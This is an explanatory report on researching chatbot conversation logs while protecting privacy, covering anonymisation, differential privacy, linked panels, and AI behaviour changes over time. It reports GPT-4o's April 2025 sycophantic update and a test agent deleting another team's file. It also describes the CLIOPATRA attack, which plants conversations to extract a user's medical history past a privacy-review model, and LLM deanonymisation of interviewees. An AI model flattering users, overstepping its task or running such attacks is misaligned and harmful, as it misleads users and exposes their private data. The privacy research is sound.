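The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance in July 2026 that sets strict conditions for calling data such as conversation records anonymous. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are safely anonymous if they contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, if nobody can match them to information about the same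 person elsewhere, and if nobody can draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual from them. Data that fail one of these tests may still count as anonymous after further analysis. But the chance of re-identification must be insignificant for everyone in the dataset.

Almost any full transcript fails the uniqueness test, because no two people type the same two hundred messages.

### Removing names

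The simplest method is to delete names, addresses, phone numbers and other direct identifiers. The conversation stays readable, so a researcher can still find the message where the chatbot gave in. But the remaining details may still identify the user. Even if the woman who asked Claude about her damp flat never typed her name, her neighbour could probably recognise her from the headaches and the router.

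Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much can still be inferred about people from anonymized conversations. They used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to remove messages in which users described themselves, for example as a mother or a 25-year-old, and then used it to predict each person's traits from the remaining messages.

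Zaman and Garimella scored the inferences with F1, which combines precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of people the model labelled as women who really are women, and recall is the share of women the model labelled correctly.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when both are high. For women, the model's precision was 0.76 and its recall was 0.50, so its F1 was about 0.6. For men, its F1 was 0.84. The average of the two F1 scores, weighted by the number of people in each group, was 0.76.

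| Trait | Llama 3.3 | A simpler classifier | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

When the model correctly identified a person's country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5 percent of their messages, so releasing shorter histories wouldn't do much to protect anonymity. The model was barely better than the simpler classifier at predicting age.

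The country score may be inflated. The paper's introduction describes a program that removes names of people and places, but the methods section mentions it only for a separate count of what users disclose. The instructions for removing self-descriptions don't cover places, so a question about traffic in Lagos may have stayed in. Brazilians can also be identified because they write in Portuguese.

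The errors affect research as well as privacy. The model missed half the women and everyone aged 45 or over, and it tended to treat technical skill as a sign that a user was male and Western. Researchers who lacked users' real details and relied on a model's guesses could mistake a difference between technical users and everyone else for a difference between men and women.

Inferring someone's traits doesn't necessarily identify them. "A Nigerian man aged 25 to 34" describes millions of people, and the EDPB counts an inference against anonymity only if it concerns an identified or identifiable individual. Zaman and Garimella didn't try to name anyone, but they showed that removing people's descriptions of themselves leaves much of the same information in place. An attacker could use that information to shorten a list of candidates.

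Other researchers have identified people from transcripts. In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted interviews in which an AI had asked 125 scientists about their use of AI. Li (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026) took the 24 interviews that mentioned published work and used language models with web search to trace six of them to specific publications. Some of these were dissertations, whose single author would be the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

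In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) judged that their system correctly named nine of 33 scientists from the same collection and got two wrong, though they couldn't fully verify the matches. Scientists who describe their publications are unusually easy to identify, so these rates don't apply to people who ask a chatbot for recipes, but they are more relevant to people who use one for specialised work.

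### Hiding people in groups

Another approach, k-anonymity, requires each person's record to match at least k − 1 others in every detail an outsider might know. In a table, this can mean replacing an exact age with a ten-year range and a town with a region. Doing this to transcripts would mean rewriting them until each group of k read alike, which would remove most of what a researcher wanted to study.

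Companies set minimum group sizes instead. Liu and colleagues call the protection in Anthropic's tool "loosely based" on k-anonymity. Tamkin and colleagues, who designed the tool, concede that formal guarantees are hard to apply to detailed written descriptions, and they rely on several layers of protection.

For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then had software group and summarise them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting anything that looked like an identifier reduced this to zero. This result is weak evidence because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings.

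Setting a minimum group size reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32, but the groups it removed held only about 7 percent of the planted strings, and so probably a similar share of the conversations. A minimum size can therefore remove many of the rarer topics while removing little of the data.

Groups can also leak information without revealing names. If everyone in a group shares a secret, anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group learns that person's secret. Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed number by subtraction. In an example from Anthropic, a table shows that 70 percent of 100 conversations had low frustration and 29 percent medium, so the remaining one must have been high. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

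A minimum group size also protects anonymity only if the conversations in a group come from different, genuine users. An attacker who adds fake conversations can make a group look large when it contains only one real person.

### The dispute over Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has a threat model, a document describing which attackers its tool must withstand. Anthropic assumes a competent outsider who has everything the company publishes about a study, knows how the tool works, and can use the web, public records and the most capable AI models. The attacker succeeds by linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, or by learning something private about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. Narrowing a group to twenty real people might be harmless if the topic is swimming but serious if the topic is ending a relationship.

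The testers from Imperial College London re-identified no one. They had two weeks, an earlier version of this document, the descriptions from the pilot, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They traced one group to a popular open-source software project, but couldn't connect the project's use to any person or small group.

This is reasonable evidence that a skilled stranger can't identify people by reading the pilot's results and searching the web. It is much weaker evidence about attacks that start before the company draws its sample, because the testers worked from finished results.

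Annamalai and colleagues designed CLIOPATRA, an attack of that type. They ran a local copy of the tool on 1,000 real WildChat conversations plus an artificial medical chat, which was the target. They assumed the attacker knew the target user's age, gender and one symptom, a list of possible diseases, and the tool's settings, including its minimum group size. The attacker could also plant conversations in the data and read the published summaries. Under these conditions, the attack extracted the user's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and its confident answers were almost always right.

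The 65 percent comes from a copy that ran on Qwen, a family of open models. When the copy used Claude models, the attack gave a confident answer for 17 percent of targets, and all of those answers were right. The attack also became less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26 percent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. Each pilot study used about 250,000 conversations.

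The tool includes a step in which a language model rates how well each summary protects privacy and removes those that rate poorly. Annamalai and colleagues tested this step separately on 163 summaries that had revealed a disease to the attacker, and it flagged none. The model's stated reasons were often that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender are common information. But Anthropic's own definition of a privacy harm includes learning that a particular person has a serious illness.

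Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but considers this "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards, so the attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the study was meant to answer. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, be grouped together, and pass automated and human review. Outside researchers can't run the tool themselves. Anthropic reviews their questions and tries them on WildChat first.

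Besides their point about insiders who know a study's design, Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious actors already run automated accounts in bulk. They also built a version of the attack whose results look harmless to a reviewer. They concede that sampling lowers the average success rate, but say the attacker can still be certain of the answer when the sample includes the target and enough planted conversations.

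Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider who plants conversations and a malicious researcher, but only as two separate people. Part of Anthropic's argument would not apply if the researcher passed a study's details to an accomplice, though the accomplice's planted conversations would still have to be included in the sample.

That obstacle is larger than the CLIOPATRA tests suggest, because the data in those tests always included the target's chat. Suppose people had 100 million conversations with Claude during the sampling period. A sample of 250,000 would include one in 400. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, which is feasible for someone with many automated accounts. But the target's conversation would also have only a one-in-400 chance of selection, and the attacker can't improve those odds. For now, this makes the attack a poor way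 to learn about a particular person. However, if the target had discussed the illness in 100 conversations, the chance that at least one was in the sample would be about 22 percent.

The draft European guidance favours Anthropic in considering the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify people, but its requirement that the risk be insignificant for every individual favours the critics.

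### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy avoids the argument about which attackers are realistic, because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows or does. The guarantee comes from randomness that the company adds to its calculations. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set E of possible results,

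Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means more privacy.

Suppose 12 conversations in a sample are about bankruptcy, and one of them is a baker's. If the company published the exact count, someone who already knew about the other 11 would learn about hers.

Instead, the company adds a random number to the count. This number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at every step. The chance of publishing "12" is then 1/3 if the baker's conversation is in the data and 1/6 if it isn't. For "15" the chances are 1/24 and 1/48. Any published number is at most twice as likely in one case as in the other, so e^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely can become at most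 two-thirds sure of either.

The example has a δ (delta) of zero. A δ above zero allows some chance that the protection fails, so δ has to be tiny. A procedure that published each conversation in full with a probability of one in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.00001. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, it would expose two or three on average.

The noise has little effect on large counts. In the baker's case, the published number is within 2 of the true one five times out of six. If 250 of 250,000 conversations showed some behaviour, the published rate would still be very close to 0.1 percent. Errors by the classifier that found the 250 cases would matter far more.

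The example claim mostly requires counts, so differential privacy suits it fairly well. But a conversation may contain forty false statements. To hide the whole conversation, the company would have to either add about forty times as much noise to the total or count only the first few statements from each conversation. The second option would discard the late messages that the claim is about, unless the company counted early and late statements separately.

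### What Urania keeps and what it loses

Urania, a system Liu and colleagues designed at Google, applies the same idea to written descriptions. As in Anthropic's tool, a language model summarises each conversation and the software converts the summary into an embedding. A version of k-means with added noise then chooses the cluster centres, and the software assigns each conversation to the nearest one.

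Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any cluster whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. Finally, a language model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

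The final model never receives private details from a conversation, so it can't leak them, but it also can't report anything the keywords don't express. For example, the conversation about the damp flat might contribute only "housing" and "letter".

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and checked how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Anthropic's tool also appeared in Urania's results. The ε totals in the table include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

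| Liu and colleagues' name for the setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the "very low" and "high" settings. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to noisy clustering, so a better clustering method might preserve more.

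Language models that compared the summaries chose Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time, but both kinds of summary averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the models scored them separately.

Even the "high" setting gives a loose guarantee. With an ε of 5, one conversation could make a result up to 148 times as likely, compared with twice as likely in the baker's case. Systems often do better in practice than their worst-case guarantee, though. An ε of 25 guarantees almost nothing, but when Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania that used this setting and ran on Claude models, the attacker could not tell a real disease from a random one. The attacker's confident answers were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent against the copy of Anthropic's tool.

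Urania's guarantee covers single conversations, not whole users, so each further conversation by the same person multiplies the limit by e^ε again. A total ε of 5 becomes 50 for someone with ten conversations in the data. Liu and colleagues describe protecting whole users as an open problem. A company could include only one conversation per person, but then nobody could follow users over time.

### Why linking raises the risk

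Linking a user's conversations helps an attacker identify the user by combining clues that are harmless separately. Suppose an attacker knows that a user is one of 10 million people, and that each conversation reveals an unrelated trait shared by one person in 20. One conversation leaves 500,000 candidates, three leave 1,250 and five leave about three. Real traits tend to be related, so the number would fall more slowly, but combinations of ordinary facts are often enough to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues cite a classic finding that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87 percent of the US population.

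Their own experiments show the same effect in text. They split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets of posts, from different communities, and had language models match users across the sets. At a setting where 90 percent of the matches were correct, the system correctly matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

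Giving users a new code name every year might not help much either. Lermen and colleagues also split other users' Reddit comments into two periods separated by a year. When the system tried to match 5,000 of the earlier histories to 10,000 later ones, it found about a third of the matches, and 99 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. Each history contained hundreds of comments, so the result suggests a risk for long chat histories more than for isolated conversations.

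Anthropic's threat model relies partly on not linking records from the same person, and the company says it would revisit the model if it supported longitudinal research. It already allows some linking in its voluntary interview programme, where its terms let it analyse one person's answers from several studies together for interviews completed after 23 March 2026.

However, a company can link conversations internally without publishing the links. It could compare each user's conversations before and after an update and record only whether the chatbot agreed with that user's false beliefs more often, less often or equally often. Each user would add 1 to a single count, no matter how many conversations they had. The noise from the baker's example would therefore protect all of a user's conversations together, and an error of about 2 in a count would hardly matter in a study of 20,000 users.

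Repeated reports on the same users weaken this protection. After twelve monthly reports, each with a limit of two, the combined limit could reach 2¹², or about 4,000. To keep the overall limit at two, the company would need to add about twelve times as much noise to each report, which would typically put a count off by around 25 users. That error is tolerable for a group of 20,000 users, but in a group of 60 teenagers who talk to the chatbot every night, it can hide the change that researchers are looking for.

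### Letting researchers in without letting records out

A secure research environment is designed for questions that can't be reduced to a count in advance and for labels that a person needs to check. The records stay on a controlled computer system, where approved analysts can read them and run programs on them but can't copy them out. Staff check any table or figure before it leaves the system. Zaman and Garimella recommend such environments for conversation data, along with binding agreements not to identify anyone and regular tests of what a model can infer.

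The clean room in OpenAI's 2025 study used some of the same controls, but the researchers received totals and didn't read messages. They could test the example claim better in an environment that let them read the messages. They could check whether a reply endorsed a false belief, see what came before it, and follow the same user into the next version.

A secure environment would also make it easier to correct mistakes. Anthropic's partners couldn't revise their questions repeatedly on Claude data, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review before the company shared it. Researchers working inside a secure environment could try twenty versions of a question and submit only the final table for review.

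Cutting the system off from the internet would block the web searches that the attacks by Li and by Lermen and colleagues depended on. Researchers would then have to install any language model they needed inside the environment. These controls wouldn't stop an analyst from recognising a relative, or from remembering an odd detail and looking it up at home. The published tables could still reveal information about individuals, so they would need minimum group sizes or added noise, as other published tables do.

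Conversation records could be anonymous for an independent researcher and still be personal data for the AI company. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says this is possible when the company can identify its users and the researcher has no realistic way of doing so. But a researcher who works on the company's behalf has to treat the data as the company would. The EDPB also warns that a contract should only supplement technical protections, since it is weaker than a legal ban because the parties can change or ignore it.

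As re-identification gets easier, secure environments have an advantage over publication. The EDPB expects the risk of re-identification to grow over time, and advises anyone who holds anonymised data to reassess that risk periodically. An operator that finds a new risk can close accounts, remove records or tighten its checks, but nobody can recall a published file once people have downloaded it. But the operator has to keep the original conversations for as long as the study runs, and someone could steal them or a court could order their disclosure.

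For linked transcripts of ordinary users, a secure environment is the most promising of these methods, because it limits what people can do with the records without changing their content. Researchers could then publish counts from the records, protected by differential privacy, for everyone else to see. No AI company has yet let outside researchers read its users' linked conversations this way, so the cost and error rate of such a system are unknown.

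## Following the same users and the same chatbot over time

Linking a person's conversations makes that person easier to identify, so researchers need a good reason to ask for linked records. The main reason is that users and chatbots both change, and a monthly average combines these changes into one number. People start asking for different things or ask in a different way, new users arrive and old ones leave, and companies update the product without changing its name.

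### Three explanations for one rise

Suppose a chatbot agrees with 10 percent of users' false statements in March and 14 percent in May, and the company releases a new version in April. The new version may not have caused the increase, even though it is the obvious explanation.

In March, the chatbot agreed with 5 percent of the false statements that users made only once and 30 percent of those they insisted on after a correction. Users insisted on a fifth of their false statements, so the chatbot agreed with 10 percent overall. The rise could come from a new version that agrees more with both kinds of statement. It could also come from 250 newcomers who insist on every false statement joining 1,000 existing users who haven't changed, assuming each person makes the same number of false statements. Or the existing users may have learned that insisting works, and now insist on 36 percent of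 their false statements.

| What happened | Agreement with existing users | Agreement with statements made once | Agreement with statements users insist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new version agrees more | 10% → 14% | 5% → 7% | 30% → 42% |
| Insistent newcomers joined | 10% → 10% | 5% → 5% | 30% → 30% |
| Existing users became more insistent | 10% → 14% | 5% → 5% | 30% → 30% |

New users, a more agreeable version of the chatbot, and more insistent users each produce the same 14 percent. Linked records show the effect of new users, because the rate for existing users stays the same. To distinguish the other two causes, researchers also need to read what people wrote and know which version replied.

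In practice, several of these changes happen together. Demographers have the same problem when a country's death rate rises, since the population may have aged or people of a given age may have become likelier to die. They split the change into two parts:

change in rate = Σ(s′ − s)r + Σs′(r′ − r)

Here s is the share of March statements that are of a given kind, r is how often the chatbot agreed with statements of that kind, and s′ and r′ are the same quantities in May. Suppose insistent statements rise from 20 to 30 percent of the total, and the chatbot's agreement with them rises from 30 to 35 percent. The average again goes from 10 to 14 percent. The first sum, 2.5 points, is the part of this increase due to the users, and the second, 1.5 points, is the part due to the chatbot.

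This calculation doesn't establish causes, and it can attribute a change to the users when the chatbot caused it. For example, if the new version corrects people so timidly that they keep arguing, the calculation will count their extra insistence as a change in the users.

### Three hundred ChatGPT histories

InVivoGPT, the dataset in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, follows people for much longer than most public collections do. Its 300 participants obtained their ChatGPT histories through the right of access in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them for a small payment. The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026.

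The researchers compared InVivoGPT with a recent release of WildChat:

| Average | All WildChat users | 300 heavy WildChat users | InVivoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 1.8 | 418 | 461 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days of activity | 2.2 | 333 | 714 |
| Hours from start to end of a conversation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 16.6 |

Much of the gap between 2.2 and 714 days comes from the datasets' entry rules, since WildChat accepted anyone and nearly 95 percent of its users had only one conversation. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users would have qualified for InVivoGPT. The middle column covers a random 300 of those 837, which makes it a fairer comparison. Even these heavy users' conversations were less than half as long as those in InVivoGPT.

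The results on human-like language are the most informative for separating changes in the chatbot from changes in its users. From mid-2024 to the end of the data, the share of ChatGPT's messages that used such language, for instance by saying "I" or expressing sympathy, rose from 30 percent to about 60 percent. Throughout, participants treated ChatGPT as human-like in 20 to 30 percent of their exchanges, for instance by saying "please". The researchers conclude that the chatbot changed while the users mostly didn't. The rates were similar across topics, so a shift towards more personal subjects probably doesn't explain the rise.

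ChatGPT also steered people more. Participants followed at least one of its suggestions for continuing in about 11 percent of conversations before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the share later rose to almost 50 percent. Longer conversations offer more suggestions to follow, so the share can rise without people becoming more compliant. The two trends may also overlap, because an offer such as "Would you like me to draft the email?" contains a first-person pronoun.

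Participants changed too, but the size of the change depends on the measure. Around the release of GPT-4o, about 40 percent of them used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month, and by mid-2025 nearly 70 percent did. A single exchange was enough to count, so heavier use alone would raise this figure. The average share of each participant's exchanges that involved companionship rose from 5.7 to 9.1 percent, a smaller but more convincing change. The share of participants who disclosed personal information at least once in a month rose from between 60 and 70 percent to over 90 percent, but heavier use could inflate that figure too.

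People also brought ChatGPT a wider range of topics. The researchers measured this with Shannon diversity, −Σp ln p, where p is each topic's share of a person's conversations. It rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, roughly equivalent to going from three equally common topics to five or six. But someone with three conversations in a month can't score above 1.1, so part of this rise may again come from people chatting more. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's users narrowed their range with experience, so the pattern may not hold for other chatbots.

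InVivoGPT links each person's conversations, but newcomers still affect its monthly figures. The average participant had been active for about two years of a three-year period, so many of the people counted in 2025 were not counted in early 2023. The researchers report that people used GPT-4o 52 percent less for programming and 33 percent more for health than they used GPT-3.5. Some of that difference could be because programmers signed up first. Anyone with the data could check this by repeating the comparison with only the participants who used both models.

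The entry rules also excluded people who had tried ChatGPT and given up, or who had used it intensely for a month and stopped. Because InVivoGPT covers only people who kept using ChatGPT, it can show how committed users' habits developed, but not whether using ChatGPT typically leads to such habits.

GPT-4o labelled all the conversations, so the labelling model didn't change halfway through. On a sample of 50 conversations, it agreed with human labels 70 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the question. That sample is too small to show whether it was equally accurate on early and late versions of ChatGPT. The researchers also lost 246 conversations because the model returned unusable output or the conversation was too long for it. This hardly affects their averages, but the lost conversations probably include some of the longest, which matter most for the example claim.

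### One history over seven months

Adam Raine's conversations are the best-known example of a pattern that no single conversation would reveal. Almost everything public about them comes from the two sides of a lawsuit. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the family's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's software flagged two or three of his messages a week for self-harm content in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025.

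According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. A reviewer who saw only those 23, one at a time, could have missed the increase over time. It becomes obvious only when someone sorts all the flagged messages by date and knows that one person wrote them.

He was also using ChatGPT much more, nearly four hours a day by March according to the complaint. A weekly count of flagged messages can therefore rise because the conversations became darker, because there were more of them, or both. Someone deciding whether a boy needs help should look at the count, but a researcher studying how the conversations changed would also need the number of flags per message.

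OpenAI disputes the account given by Adam Raine's family. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. In its answer to the court, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes the filing's claim that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and reports that the company pointed to misuse of the product and earlier mental health problems.

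Some of these claims are compatible. Fortune (2025), summarising the complaint, reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and often didn't, which could be true even if it offered them 100 times. In the family's most quoted statistic, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and he mentioned it 213 times. These counts alone don't show who kept returning to the subject, because a reply that recommends a suicide hotline is also a mention, and chatbots usually write more than their users.

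The dates of the 100 referrals would be more informative. If ChatGPT made most of them early on and few in the final weeks, that would support the allegation that its safeguards weakened as the relationship developed, while an even spread would count against it. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and by December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Even a complete history of one person can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The history would also have to identify the model version, because OpenAI was updating GPT-4o during those months. One well-known update could not have played a part, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died.

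More histories may become public through court cases. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had combined several such cases into one proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. These histories could reveal patterns to look for in other users, but not how common those patterns are.

### Giving the same test to a changing chatbot

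Testers can find out whether the chatbot has changed by sending the same set of messages to each version, with the same settings, and comparing the replies. This test would identify the more agreeable version in the earlier example, because newcomers and insistent users don't affect the results.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), made this approach well known. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks through the API. In the first draft, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98 to 2 percent. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the test contained only primes, so a model that had merely switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would appear to have lost this ability. In the revised version, which included numbers that weren't prime, accuracy fell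 from 84 to 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve.

The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which a person copying the code would have left out. Repeating a test can reveal that something changed, but someone still has to read the answers to find out what changed.

Testers also need to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues found that two runs of the same question in a chat interface disagreed about 5 percent of the time. In a test of 1,000 questions, about 52 answers would flip. If each flip is equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the total number of correct answers will typically differ by about 7, the square root of 52, and only rarely by more than 14. A change of less than 1.4 percentage points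 could therefore easily be chance. Testers can measure this variation for their own questions by running the test twice on the same day.

Tests written in advance contain few conversations like those people have after months of use. Researchers with records of real conversations can make up for this by replaying them. They give both versions of a chatbot the same conversation up to message 79, for example, and compare their next replies. The replay has to stop there, but one reply is enough to see whether a version gives in at that point, and researchers can repeat the comparison on thousands of conversations.

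Companies change chatbots without renaming them, and testers who wait for an announcement may miss the change, so it is better to test on a schedule.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such change in unusual detail. In late April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that the release notes contained too little information.

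The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also added to it.

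OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard test sets gave generally good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

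An A/B test is good for finding out which version people prefer, but flattery is pleasant, so a larger test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Running the same set of flattery-inviting prompts on the old and new versions would have had a better chance of catching the problem. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

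A user who talked to "GPT-4o" throughout that week may have talked to three different products:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Gradual release of the updated model |
| 27 April, late at night | New hidden instructions for the updated model |
| 28–29 April | Return to the earlier model, over about 24 hours |

During the release and the rollback, two people could have been using different versions at the same time, so a record marked "GPT-4o, 28 April" does not identify which version wrote the reply.

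Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the update was. Donated histories could help estimate one. At their average pace, InVivoGPT's 300 participants would have had about 4,600 exchanges with ChatGPT over four days. If flattery rose among the same people when the update arrived and fell when OpenAI withdrew it, new users couldn't explain the pattern, and it would be a strange coincidence for everyone's habits to change and then change back. Few updates allow such a clean comparison, because companies rarely reverse them.

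### An outside tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to test many companies' models repeatedly. Gray Swan runs 17 sets of tests on new releases and publishes the results with the date of each measurement. The tracker had 78 model reports at launch. The tests cover sycophancy and manipulative design as well as misuse and cheating. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in a model's training data, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour.

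The cheating test gives an AI agent ordinary tasks and counts how often it takes an illegitimate shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so the score doesn't depend on a single lucky run. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

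A tracker like this is well suited to comparing models on identical tasks. Outsiders can also use it to check a company's claim that a new release behaves better, without asking the company for data. But at launch, 54 models had results for chemical misuse and only 20 for cheating, so some models can't be compared with their predecessors.

Gray Swan's researchers also chose the situations, so the tracker's sycophancy score of 17.0 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen doesn't show how often the model flatters people in their own conversations. Set tasks also leave out months of shared history and the ways users adapt to a chatbot. A version could do better on every test while people came to rely on it more heavily. If testers run each release only once, they won't notice when the company changes the product a month later under the same name.

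### What a standing panel would need

A standing panel would follow a group of users for years and test the chatbot on a schedule over the same period. No donated collection so far does both.

Panels are efficient at measuring change because each person serves as their own comparison. The similarity between one person's conversations helps here, although it is a drawback when researchers want to estimate how common a behaviour is. If ρ is the correlation between people's results in two months, a panel needs 1 − ρ times as many people as each of two separate monthly samples would. With ρ at 0.6, a panel of 400 people measures change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,000 each.

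However, panel members know that someone will read their chats, which may change how they write. InVivoGPT avoided this problem by asking for histories that people had already written. Researchers running a standing panel can't avoid it completely, but they could collect each member's earlier conversations on joining and check whether the person started writing differently afterwards.

It would also need the following.

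1. Consent for years of collection, including from versions of the chatbot that don't exist yet, with an easy way to leave. InVivoGPT's researchers will delete their data within three years of finishing the project, which limits what later researchers can do with it.

2. Linked records, collected often. People delete chats, so monthly exports would lose fewer of them than one export at the end. The Center for Humane Technology also wants researchers to be able to see how features such as memory influenced a conversation. Regular questionnaires could track loneliness or sleep, which the chats may not mention.

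3. A version log that records the model, hidden instructions, memory and safety filters behind each reply. Only the company can supply a complete log. Without one, researchers could run a fixed test every day through the ordinary chat interface, using several accounts with invented histories. A sudden shift in the answers would reveal many unannounced changes, though not what caused them.

4. A plan for people who drop out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 members become heavily dependent on the chatbot. If half of them leave the panel, along with a fifth of the others, the researchers will find 50 dependent people among the remaining 770, or 6.5 percent instead of 10. If they know nothing about the 230 who left, they can say only that the true rate is between 5 and 28 percent. A short exit survey, or phone calls to a random sample of leavers, would narrow that range considerably. New members should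 join regularly to represent new users, but researchers should analyse them separately so that they don't create a false trend.

5. Access to retired models. A better test for sycophancy might appear in 2028, and researchers would want to run it on the versions that panel members used in 2026. They can't do that if the company has switched those versions off. A company could keep old versions available to researchers, along with the hidden instructions that went with them. If it refuses, the panel can at least save a large set of replies from every version while it is still running. Researchers could relabel those replies later, but they couldn't ask the old version anything new.

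Testing the example claim would require most of this. Linked records would show whether the same people got more agreement after a release, and replaying their conversations on both versions would show how much of the increase came from the chatbot. It is harder to establish whether the agreement then harmed them, and randomised trials lasting weeks are better suited to that.

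## What controlled experiments show that conversation records cannot

Conversation records can show that a chatbot's heaviest users are lonelier than other people, but not whether the chatbot made them lonely. Surveys have the same weakness. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects people's social lives, or other circumstances explain the pattern. For instance, a teenager with no trusted adult to talk to might be both lonelier and quicker to confide in a chatbot.

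### What random assignment adds

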